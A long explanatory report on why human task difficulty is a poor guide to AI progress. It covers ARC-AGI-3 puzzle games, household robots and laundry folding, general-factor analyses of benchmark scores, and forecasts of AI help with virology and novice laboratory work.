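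Other evidence points to much better vision. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. Finishing a long game takes a lot of reading and navigation, but a player can recover from small mistakes, so it requires less accurate vision than counting line crossings without error.

### How little a score near zero reveals

In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score of 7.8% "scandalous". Two months later, Astra scored almost perfectly. ARC Prize was surprised as well. Before the launch, it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that AI could finish. But once a leading model understood a game, it usually needed about as many moves as a person.

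Scores can jump like this when a task needs several abilities at once. The foundation lists four for ARC-AGI-3: exploring, working out the rules, choosing a goal and planning. As a simplification, suppose that an AI finishes a game only if it succeeds at all four, and that it succeeds at each independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each ability works | Chance of finishing the game |
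|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 98% | 92% |

An AI could improve from 30% to 50% on every ability and still look hopeless, while the same 20-point gain from 70% to 90% would look like a breakthrough. Squaring the efficiency score makes early progress even harder to see.

AI will not necessarily soon pass every test that people find easy. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years because larger models alone didn't solve it, and progress required models that could reason. The games also share an advantage with mathematics, since a program can immediately check whether a player has completed a level, and an AI can replay similar games as often as its developers can afford. Failing a test that people find easy shows that an AI lacks something, but gives little indication of how long developers will take to add it.

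### Tests chosen because AI fails them

The foundation says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. It keeps only games that some people can finish, and it introduces a new version as AI catches up with the old one. These tests therefore exaggerate how often a task's difficulty differs between people and AI, much as the surprising examples in Moravec's paradox do.

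Suppose people find 100 tasks easy and AI can do 90 of them. A test built from the other ten would accurately show people scoring 100% and AI scoring 0%. Someone who sees only that test might conclude that AI can't do tasks that people find easy, although it can do 90% of them.

In the ordinary exams that Li and colleagues studied, few of the questions that students found easy were hard for most of the models. This is very different from the results on visual puzzles because nobody chose the exam questions to defeat AI.

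Selected tests are still useful for finding out what AI lacks. ARC-AGI-1 showed a clear difference between models that reasoned and models that didn't, at a time when both did well on many other tests. But forecasters can't use selected tests to estimate how closely difficulty for humans matches difficulty for AI, because the designers were looking for tasks where the two differ. According to Faisal, ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. AI's first scores will probably be low again, since a test that today's models could pass wouldn't measure what they lack.

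## Why are household chores taking so much longer than expected?

Household chores are taking longer to automate than expected because robots have to handle objects that never look quite the same twice, and they have very little recorded experience to learn from. In late 2026, people in San Francisco can hire a humanoid robot to clean their home, but a person operates it remotely.

### Forecasts about housework

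The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry by about 2022. For *The future(s) of unpaid work*, Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues (2023) asked 65 AI experts from universities, company laboratories and business about housework in much more detail. According to Jesus College, Oxford, 29 came from the UK and 36 from Japan. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so the dates of their five-year forecasts have already passed.

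The experts estimated by what percentage AI could cut the time people spend on each of 17 tasks in five years and in ten. The exercise followed the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and may then revise their own. Experts with the highest and lowest estimates for a task also explained them in writing for the others to read. Of the 65 experts, 57 revised at least one estimate, and the answers moved closer together. The table shows the average forecasts for ten of the tasks.

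| Task | Time saved within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Teaching a child | 27% | 40% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Making and mending clothes | 22% | 29% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

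Across all 17 tasks, the experts expected AI to save an average of 27% of the time within five years and 39% within ten. They expected it to save more time on housework (44% within ten years) than on care (28%).

This order only loosely follows human difficulty. Sewing takes practice and came near the bottom, but so did looking after a small child, which most parents manage without formal training. The experts were told to consider only what was technically possible, but they may have placed childcare there for other reasons, since most of their written explanations about care concerned things like privacy and whether parents would accept a machine.

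The experts' figures for folding and teaching were only three points apart, a small gap given that answers for each task typically varied by about 20 points from expert to expert. Five years later, a chatbot can explain fractions to a child at any hour, though teaching involves more than explaining, while hardly any household has a machine that folds clothes.

The error in the 31% forecast for ironing and folding is hard to measure exactly because the question asked what AI could automate, and that could come true before many people owned the machine. But if "could" means that a household could rely on the machine, the forecast was too optimistic.

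The forecasts varied somewhat with the experts' backgrounds. Experts in the UK expected AI to save 42% of the time spent on household chores within ten years, compared with 36% for those in Japan. People working in company laboratories and start-ups were more cautious (35%) than academics (40%) or business people (42%), perhaps because building these systems had taught them how long development takes.

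Japanese men were the least optimistic group, forecasting 35%, compared with 38% for both Japanese and British women and 46% for British men. If housework looks easy to people who don't do it, they should have been the most optimistic, since only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any in a 2016 survey. But some of them doubted that many families would pay for such expensive machines, so their forecasts depended on demand as well as on how hard they thought the chores were.

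### What home robots can do in late 2026

The best-reported service is Tau Robotics, a start-up that began sending humanoid robots to San Francisco homes in the summer of 2026. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported that the robots had cleaned more than 50 apartments and condominiums by early September. Each robot cost $30 an hour. The robots vacuum, wipe surfaces, scrub toilets and take out the rubbish, but more slowly than a human cleaner.

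A trained operator controls each Tau robot remotely, using its cameras. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, says in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot can't climb stairs by itself and that people mostly direct where it vacuums. In November, another founder said it could vacuum and mop without human help. Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that in December the operator decided when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over. It is unclear how much of an hour's cleaning the robot does by itself.

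Tau's robots fold laundry and make beds by copying the movements of a human pilot, which sensors transmit to them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a test by an *MIT Technology Review* reporter. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot knocked things over and left taps dripping.

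Other home robots also depend on people. Fortune (2026) reports that Neo, a humanoid made by 1X, did none of its tasks autonomously when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it. In Beijing and Shenzhen, customers can book an AI-run robot, but a human cleaner comes with it and an engineer helps it into the flat. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) describes such services as largely a way for companies to gather data.

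More independent robots may be on the way. In June, a company in Wuhan announced free trials of 100 home robots, which it says can cook, clean and do the laundry (Yan, 2026, *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*). *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes the same robot serving bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, but in a model apartment. Robots can start more easily in businesses than in homes. DYNA Robotics says that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use its technology, and that its new robot, Taku, can load washers and fold towels without help (ABC News, 2026, *Meet Taku*).

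### How to fold one shirt

A folding test can leave out much of the job. In the LeHome Challenge, a 2026 robotics contest described in *Learning to Fold* (2026), each garment starts flat on a table. The test in *DeMaVLA* (2026) starts earlier, with the garment in a basket, and the robot has five minutes to pick it up, spread it out and fold it.

A person who takes a crumpled shirt from a basket finds the shoulders almost at once, even if one is underneath. A robot has to work out where the hidden parts are from the parts its cameras can see, then grip the right place. *ALOE* (2026), which trained a robot to fold laundry, counts a grasp as a failure if the gripper closes on nothing or picks up several layers of cloth.

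Next, the shirt has to be flat. A person gives it a shake and expects the sleeves to swing out. To plan the same movement, a robot needs some way to predict how the cloth will move, which is much harder than for a solid object. Six numbers describe exactly where a mug is and which way it is turned. A T-shirt is roughly two rectangles of cloth, a front and a back, each measuring 55 by 65 cm. Marking a point every 5 cm gives 12 × 14 = 168 points on each rectangle, or 336 in all. Each point has three coordinates, so the shirt takes 1,008 numbers to describe. Most of these numbers change when the robot lifts a corner, and they still leave out the small creases.

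A person folding clothes feels the fabric start to slide and tightens their grip. To detect the slip, a robot needs touch sensors or a camera close enough to see it. The roboticist Benjie Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that touch sensors are delicate, expensive and far behind cameras. Some companies therefore put a camera on the robot's wrist and estimate force from how the rubber fingers and the object bend. This works better than Holson expected, but the camera needs a clear view. *Instant-Fold* (2026) lists slipping grippers and the robot blocking its own overhead camera among the causes of failure on real clothes.

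If a sleeve does fall, a person picks it up and carries on, but a robot has to detect the mistake and choose whether to continue or flatten the shirt again. In *FoldNet++* (2026), a robot folding T-shirts could usually recover from its mistakes if it had enough time. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), robots learned corrections from their own failures. They became reliable at many tasks with rigid objects but never at folding a towel, because they had to keep hold of thin cloth with both grippers while its shape kept changing.

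Small changes in the starting position can matter too. The robot in *FoldBack* (2026) folded trousers in 80% of trials when the trousers lay at the angle used in training, but in only 60% (nine out of 15) when they lay 20 to 30 degrees from that angle. With so few trials, the size of the drop is uncertain, though a competing method also fell, from 67% to 40%.

The same robot succeeded in 67% of 60 trials with clothes it hadn't trained on. At that rate, a person would have to refold about ten items in a load of 30. Even a robot that folded 99% of garments correctly would fold a whole load without a mistake only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

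### Why robots have so little experience

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable collection of robot movements exists, so researchers have to make one. Usually, a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times while the robot records its camera images and movements, and a model then learns to imitate the recordings.

Open X-Embodiment, one of the largest shared collections of robot data, contains more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot, each recording one robot's attempt at a task. If each lasts 30 seconds, the whole collection would take just under a year to watch. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. A person reading five tokens a second, which is fairly fast, would need about 95,000 years to read that much.

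The comparison is rough because a second of video contains far more raw data than a few words. But robot recordings are also harder to share between different robots. A fixed arm can reach across a table without losing its balance, whereas a humanoid may have to move its hips and feet to stay upright. According to The Conversation, one robot can still learn from another what a shirt looks like or how to recognise a trapped sleeve, but it then has to work out the movements for its own body.

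Folding seems to need a lot of data even on a single robot. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used 6.5 hours of demonstrations to train a robot to fold clothes, while 16 minutes was enough for a perfect score at picking up fruit. Both tests used only the kinds of scenes and objects the robot had trained with.

Simulation takes less human work, because a program can generate thousands of virtual shirts without anyone resetting a table. The system in *Instant-Fold* learned this way and then folded real garments without any real-world training data. But real cloth sometimes behaved differently from simulated cloth. The edges of one stiff garment stuck out instead of hanging down, and other garments slid on a slippery table.

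Paid cleaning is another way to collect data. Tau records every session and trains its AI on the footage, so customers' fees help fund the training. It had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November, but Koch plans 1,000 a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each took an hour, they would produce about 52,000 hours of footage a year, roughly six times the length of Open X-Embodiment on the assumption above.

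### The robot that outran Usain Bolt

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. Robots reached this speed before they could reliably do a chore that most adults can manage.

Running also shows that chores are hard for robots for reasons beyond movement. The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox suggests that running should be hard for machines, because natural selection has been improving it for so long. But a sprinter on a track repeats much the same movement on an unchanging surface. Powerful motors help with that, as fast circuits help with arithmetic, but they don't help a robot find a hidden sleeve.

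### Could chores fall quickly?

Holson, who works at Robust AI, expected useful home robots to be at least 15 years away. In September 2025, he published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key, and thought the hardest might take a year or 18 months. Within about three months, a robot from the start-up Physical Intelligence had done 11 of them, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. Holson had assumed that some of the tasks would need force sensors, but the robot had none, and more demonstrations were enough. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away.

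Developers also build newer robot models from models that have already learned from text and images, so a robot that has to fill a teapot doesn't need to learn from scratch what a teapot is.

Several results from 2026 suggest that robots are getting better at handling unfamiliar objects. *FoldBack* scored 67% on new clothes, compared with 37% and 28% for the two other methods it tested. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot arm scored 82.5% on longer tasks with objects it hadn't trained on, compared with 47.5% for a model without the same preparatory training. The tests were small, with ten attempts per task, and gave credit for completing part of a task.

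However, Holson warns that a robot may fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards working in more varied conditions seems to require about ten times as much data. *DeMaVLA* used 37 hours of recordings for four kinds of garment, so two such steps would require 3,700 hours. Collecting that much would be an enormous amount of work for a university laboratory, but it would take less than a month at the rate of cleaning Koch is planning.

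More data won't necessarily make robots safe enough to work alone around children. Koch expects to phase out the operators in 2028 or 2029, but he has a service to sell. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, thinks the science needs another decade and says even picking things up off the floor is still a challenge. Holson points to self-driving cars. Waymo was testing on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. If home robots took as long to go from the late 2025 demonstrations to a product, they would arrive in about 2040.

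## Does one impressive feat show general ability?

When a person does something impressive, it is good evidence that they have other abilities too. Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, even more consistently than people do, so an impressive feat by an AI suggests that it will beat other AIs on other tests. It doesn't suggest that the AI can do everything people find easier than that feat.

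### Why the inference works for people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers have since found the same pattern across many sets of tests, populations and cultures. Ilić and Gignac (2023) report in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* that the average correlation between two such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

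Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, a single underlying ability that contributes to every score:

score = loading × general ability + specific part

Scores and ability are both measured in standard deviations from the average. (About two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of it.) The loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how strongly the test depends on general ability. The specific part covers whatever affects only that test, such as practice or luck.

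If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.7 give a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is close to the human figure. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average in mathematics does better than about 98% of people. The best guess for their vocabulary score is 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 standard deviations above average, better than about 84% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, there is an 87% chance that their vocabulary is above average. Someone exceptional at mathematics is therefore probably good at other mental tasks, but less exceptional at them.

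Psychologists still dispute what the general factor is. Some think it is a real capacity, such as mental speed. Others think it only summarises the results of tests that draw on overlapping sets of smaller mental processes. Either view is adequate for making predictions about people. But if overlap is the explanation, a machine that passes a test using different processes may not show the same correlation between test scores.

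People also know what almost everyone can do. Without any theory of intelligence, they can assume that a great mathematician can fold a shirt, because nearly every adult can. That fact about adults doesn't support the same assumption about an AI that is great at mathematics.

### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis describes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* how IBM's Deep Blue proved this wrong. Deep Blue chose superb moves but couldn't answer a question about what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one.

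Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. In 1996, world champion Garry Kasparov beat Deep Blue by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, which Deep Blue couldn't do to him. But an improved Deep Blue won the rematch a year later, even though it still lacked that ability. Hofstadter had assumed that a machine would have to become good at chess in the way a person does.

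Rodney Brooks (2017) describes the general mistake as confusing performance with competence. Performance is what a system did on one task, and competence is the wider ability that people infer from it. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, a traveller may reasonably also ask them how to pay on the bus. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park will also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but couldn't answer either question.

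That example is out of date, because today's leading language models can label the photo and answer the questions. Brooks was writing about systems built for one task, such as AlphaGo, which couldn't adapt to a small change in the rules of Go the way a good human player could. Language models have much broader abilities, but their performance on one task can still mislead people about how they will do on another.

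One of the four fallacies on Mitchell's 2021 list is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum, so that any success counts as progress towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue and GPT-3.

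GPT-3 now looks like a poor example of the fallacy. Its successors write software and prove theorems, whereas nobody developed Deep Blue's chess search into a general system. Some impressive feats are early steps toward general ability, but the feat alone doesn't show which ones are.

A test's name can make the error more likely. Mitchell notes that when programs beat people's scores on a "reading comprehension" dataset, headlines announced that computers were becoming better readers than humans. Such programs may have learned statistical shortcuts that work on the dataset but not on other texts.

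### Judging an AI by its worst answer

People can make the opposite mistake when an AI gets something easy wrong. Brooks imagines a shopper who asks an employee in a large hardware store for an electrical fitting, and the employee sends them to the garden tools. The shopper will ask somebody else about a bathroom fixture, because an employee who makes that mistake probably doesn't know the store. A silly mistake by an AI is much weaker evidence that it lacks related abilities.

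The Yale Review gives an example from school mathematics. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Subtracting them gives the wrong answer, 185. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this substantially lowered the scores of every model they tested.

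A child who subtracts the small kiwis probably doesn't understand the problem, and a teacher would expect them to struggle with harder ones. The models had done much better on the same problems without the extra detail, so they could do the arithmetic but often made mistakes when given irrelevant information. That is a serious weakness in a system that reads messy business documents, but it was no reason to predict that AI couldn't prove a major theorem in 2026.

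Poor performance can also hide competence. When small models miscounted letters, researchers could often read the correct count from the numbers inside the network. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that some people judge AI by its best results and others by its worst, and that this choice is closely related to how capable they think AI is overall. Four academics argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived. They define general intelligence as breadth and depth of ability, without requiring perfection, as Duraisamy (2026) explains in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. That standard is fair, since no person is good at everything. But a system could meet it and still fail at a particular job, so a forecaster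 also needs to know which tasks it fails at.

### Language models have a general factor too

AI models' scores on different tests are closely related, so one feat by a model is some evidence about its other abilities. Ilić and Gignac took results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591 models, most of them fairly small. The twelve tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, history, law and common sense.

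Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% for people. By the same arithmetic, a model two standard deviations above average on one test should be about 1.5 above average on another, with a 98% chance of being above average, compared with 87% for a person. One good result is therefore better evidence of general ability when comparing language models with one another than when comparing people.

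Part of the difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, so luck affected scores less than it would on a test short enough for a person to finish. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence tests, so Ilić and Gignac chose not to call their factor "artificial general intelligence".

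Mixing old and new models, or small and large ones, also raises the correlations. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older, but within a single class, shoe size is almost useless as a guide to reading. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for those in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that some benchmarks include models released years apart, and a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything.

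Krakauer looked at models from different periods separately. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared, a single factor explained only 64%. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to establish it. Rankings can also differ by chance. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models, warns that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

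### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the idea of a general factor further by giving each model a single capability score, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The researchers estimated capability at 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

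They fitted these curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On average, the curves explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the curves' accuracy, because the researchers calculated them from the same scores they used to fit the curves. Still, one number per model accounted for most of the differences between models.

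Epoch AI now publishes a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. It likens the index to an IQ test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A program like Deep Blue, for example, would do terribly on almost all the benchmarks.

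### Better at everything, but still bad at chores

A strong general factor does not support the idea that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can do an ordinary job. The invented success rates below show why.

| | Olympiad problems | Programming tasks | Household chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| System B | 70% | 55% | 5% |
| System C | 95% | 80% | 9% |
| Typical person | 1% | 5% | 95% |

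System B beats A on every test, and C beats B. Across the three systems, the correlation between any two columns is above 0.99, so a single general factor would explain almost all the variation in their scores. Someone who knew only the olympiad scores could correctly predict which system is best at chores, but not how well it does them. C solves 95% of olympiad problems but fails at chores 91% of the time.

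The general factor can't show whether chores are easy or hard for the three systems. It is calculated from correlations, which depend only on how far each score is from the average for that test. If every system's success rate on chores were 80 percentage points higher, the general factor would be the same.

A general factor therefore ranks the models but does not show whether tasks increase in difficulty in the same order for them as for people. The capability scale also ranks benchmarks by difficulty, but it estimates that difficulty from the models' results. Epoch AI states in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that its index reflects how hard tasks are for AIs, not for people.

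If the table included people, a single ability score could no longer describe every entry. Olympiad problems are easiest and chores hardest for systems A, B and C, while the opposite is true for the typical person.

### Why are good models good at so much?

The general factor could exist for two reasons, which Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would rise together in either case.

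Epoch AI found that a general factor explained about half of the variation on benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The next factor, which was only borderline significant, captured some of the remaining differences. It separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models with the highest scores on this factor were all Claude models.

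Anthropic's focus on programming had not made Claude equally strong at mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as some evidence, though not very strong, for the contingent explanation. The gap has since narrowed. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general level. Six months later, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis under Alpöge's guidance.

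Someone who noticed only that Claude was weaker at mathematics than its rivals could have been badly surprised, because a model can be worse than other models and still be far better than almost any person. Anthropic could also work on the weakness once it chose to.

### Will AI's abilities stay uneven?

People often call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that they are very uneven when tasks are ranked by how hard humans find them. Researchers disagree about whether this will last. If it does, a feat like the Riemann proof will remain a poor guide to what else AI can do. If AI soon fills its gaps, people who inferred general ability from one feat will be roughly right, though a little early, but because AI improved at other tasks and not because the feat showed general ability.

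Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model with the same result on every task scores 0, whether it is above or below the human average. They illustrated the method with a mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

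| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe jaggedness as a structural property of how developers currently build and scale AI. Yet in their example, jaggedness fell by about 40% from one model to the next.

Two tasks are too few to settle the question, and the fall came partly from a limit on the mathematics scores. The contest has 15 questions, and human entrants averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a perfect paper would be only (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that limit, while its visual score could still rise much further. On any fixed set of tests with maximum scores, the scores of a model that keeps improving will eventually look more uniform, even if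 its lead over people in mathematics continues to grow.

Several people expect the unevenness to last. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner argued that AI's abilities would remain extremely uneven. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the same autumn that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In METR's November tests, models that could finish a week's programming couldn't design a useful AI evaluation.

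One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* argues that a system is only as useful as its worst component, so one weakness can stop an AI from automating a job that it mostly does well. For example, an AI might do nine of a job's ten essential parts perfectly but succeed at the tenth only 20% of the time. Its average success rate across the parts would be 92%, but it would complete the whole job only 20% of the time.

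The evidence that gaps in AI ability close quickly is also strong, at least for tasks on a computer. Letter counting stopped being a problem for models that could run code. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to nearly perfect within months. Claude's relative weakness in mathematics also shrank.

Some of the lasting unevenness in AI's abilities may come from selection, since Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention. But selection can't explain AI's trouble with laundry, because AI Impacts was already asking about it in 2016.

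If Epoch AI's contingent explanation is right, companies can keep filling gaps, but they have to buy suitable data and computing power for each one. Progress would then look general as long as the money lasted, and tasks nobody worked on would lag behind. If the deep explanation is right, those neglected tasks should improve too. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models haven't been trained for, to see whether generally better models also do better on it. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen in training, which makes the test difficult.

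An AI that learned from experience as well as people do could fill many gaps in its abilities without a company preparing it for each one. Epoch AI tested this kind of learning by letting models attempt a complex board game repeatedly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the models struggled to learn from their attempts. This result may already be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 two months later.

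## Has human difficulty misled forecasts of dangerous capabilities?

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated dangerous AI capabilities, as they might if they assumed that AI finds the same tasks difficult as humans do. Biology experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test after 2030, but it did so in April 2025. Later that year, forecasters expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did. Few of these forecasters recorded their reasons, so relying on human difficulty is only one possible cause of their errors.

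People may assume that AI won't be able to help with a dangerous act for years because a person needs years of training to do it, so the danger looks distant. But the danger can look immediate when AI gets an expert's score on a test, because people may assume that it can also do whatever the expert finds easy, or talk a beginner through it.

### A virology test passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated when AI would reach various capabilities, and how each would affect the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments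 that have gone wrong.

Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological risks.

The test is very hard for people. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on matched sets of questions. An expert who knows how poorly colleagues score could easily conclude that AI is far from passing. But experts who underestimated the pace of progress would have given the same late dates, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

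The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team's test score. The experts therefore considered that score an important sign of danger, but most didn't realise how close AI was to reaching it.

### Beginners in the laboratory

A high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help someone do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models provide such help in a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core of the trial.

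Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict these results. The table shows the forecasters' median predictions and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

| | Complete the core tasks without AI | With AI |
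|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast implied about 21 successes among the people with AI, but there were only four. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about a third of the time. There were also signs that AI helped: the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, however, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

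The virologists did worst, partly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. People who have practised a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn. The planners made the opposite mistake about growing cells. They expected beginners to find it difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of those without AI and 69% of those with AI managed it.

### What held the beginners back

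One explanation for the result is that laboratory work takes practical skill that a chatbot can't pass on. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Written tests don't reveal this problem, because experts write the questions.

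The models' mistakes also mattered. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that began with a choice they could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a correct choice and a suitable method in the laboratory, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

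The models often gave wrong advice about the choice, so part of their failure was in desk work, the kind of task for which an expert's test score seemed most relevant.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. But after learning the first trial's result, the forecasters expected little change. They predicted that 7% of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have first overestimated AI and then underestimated it.

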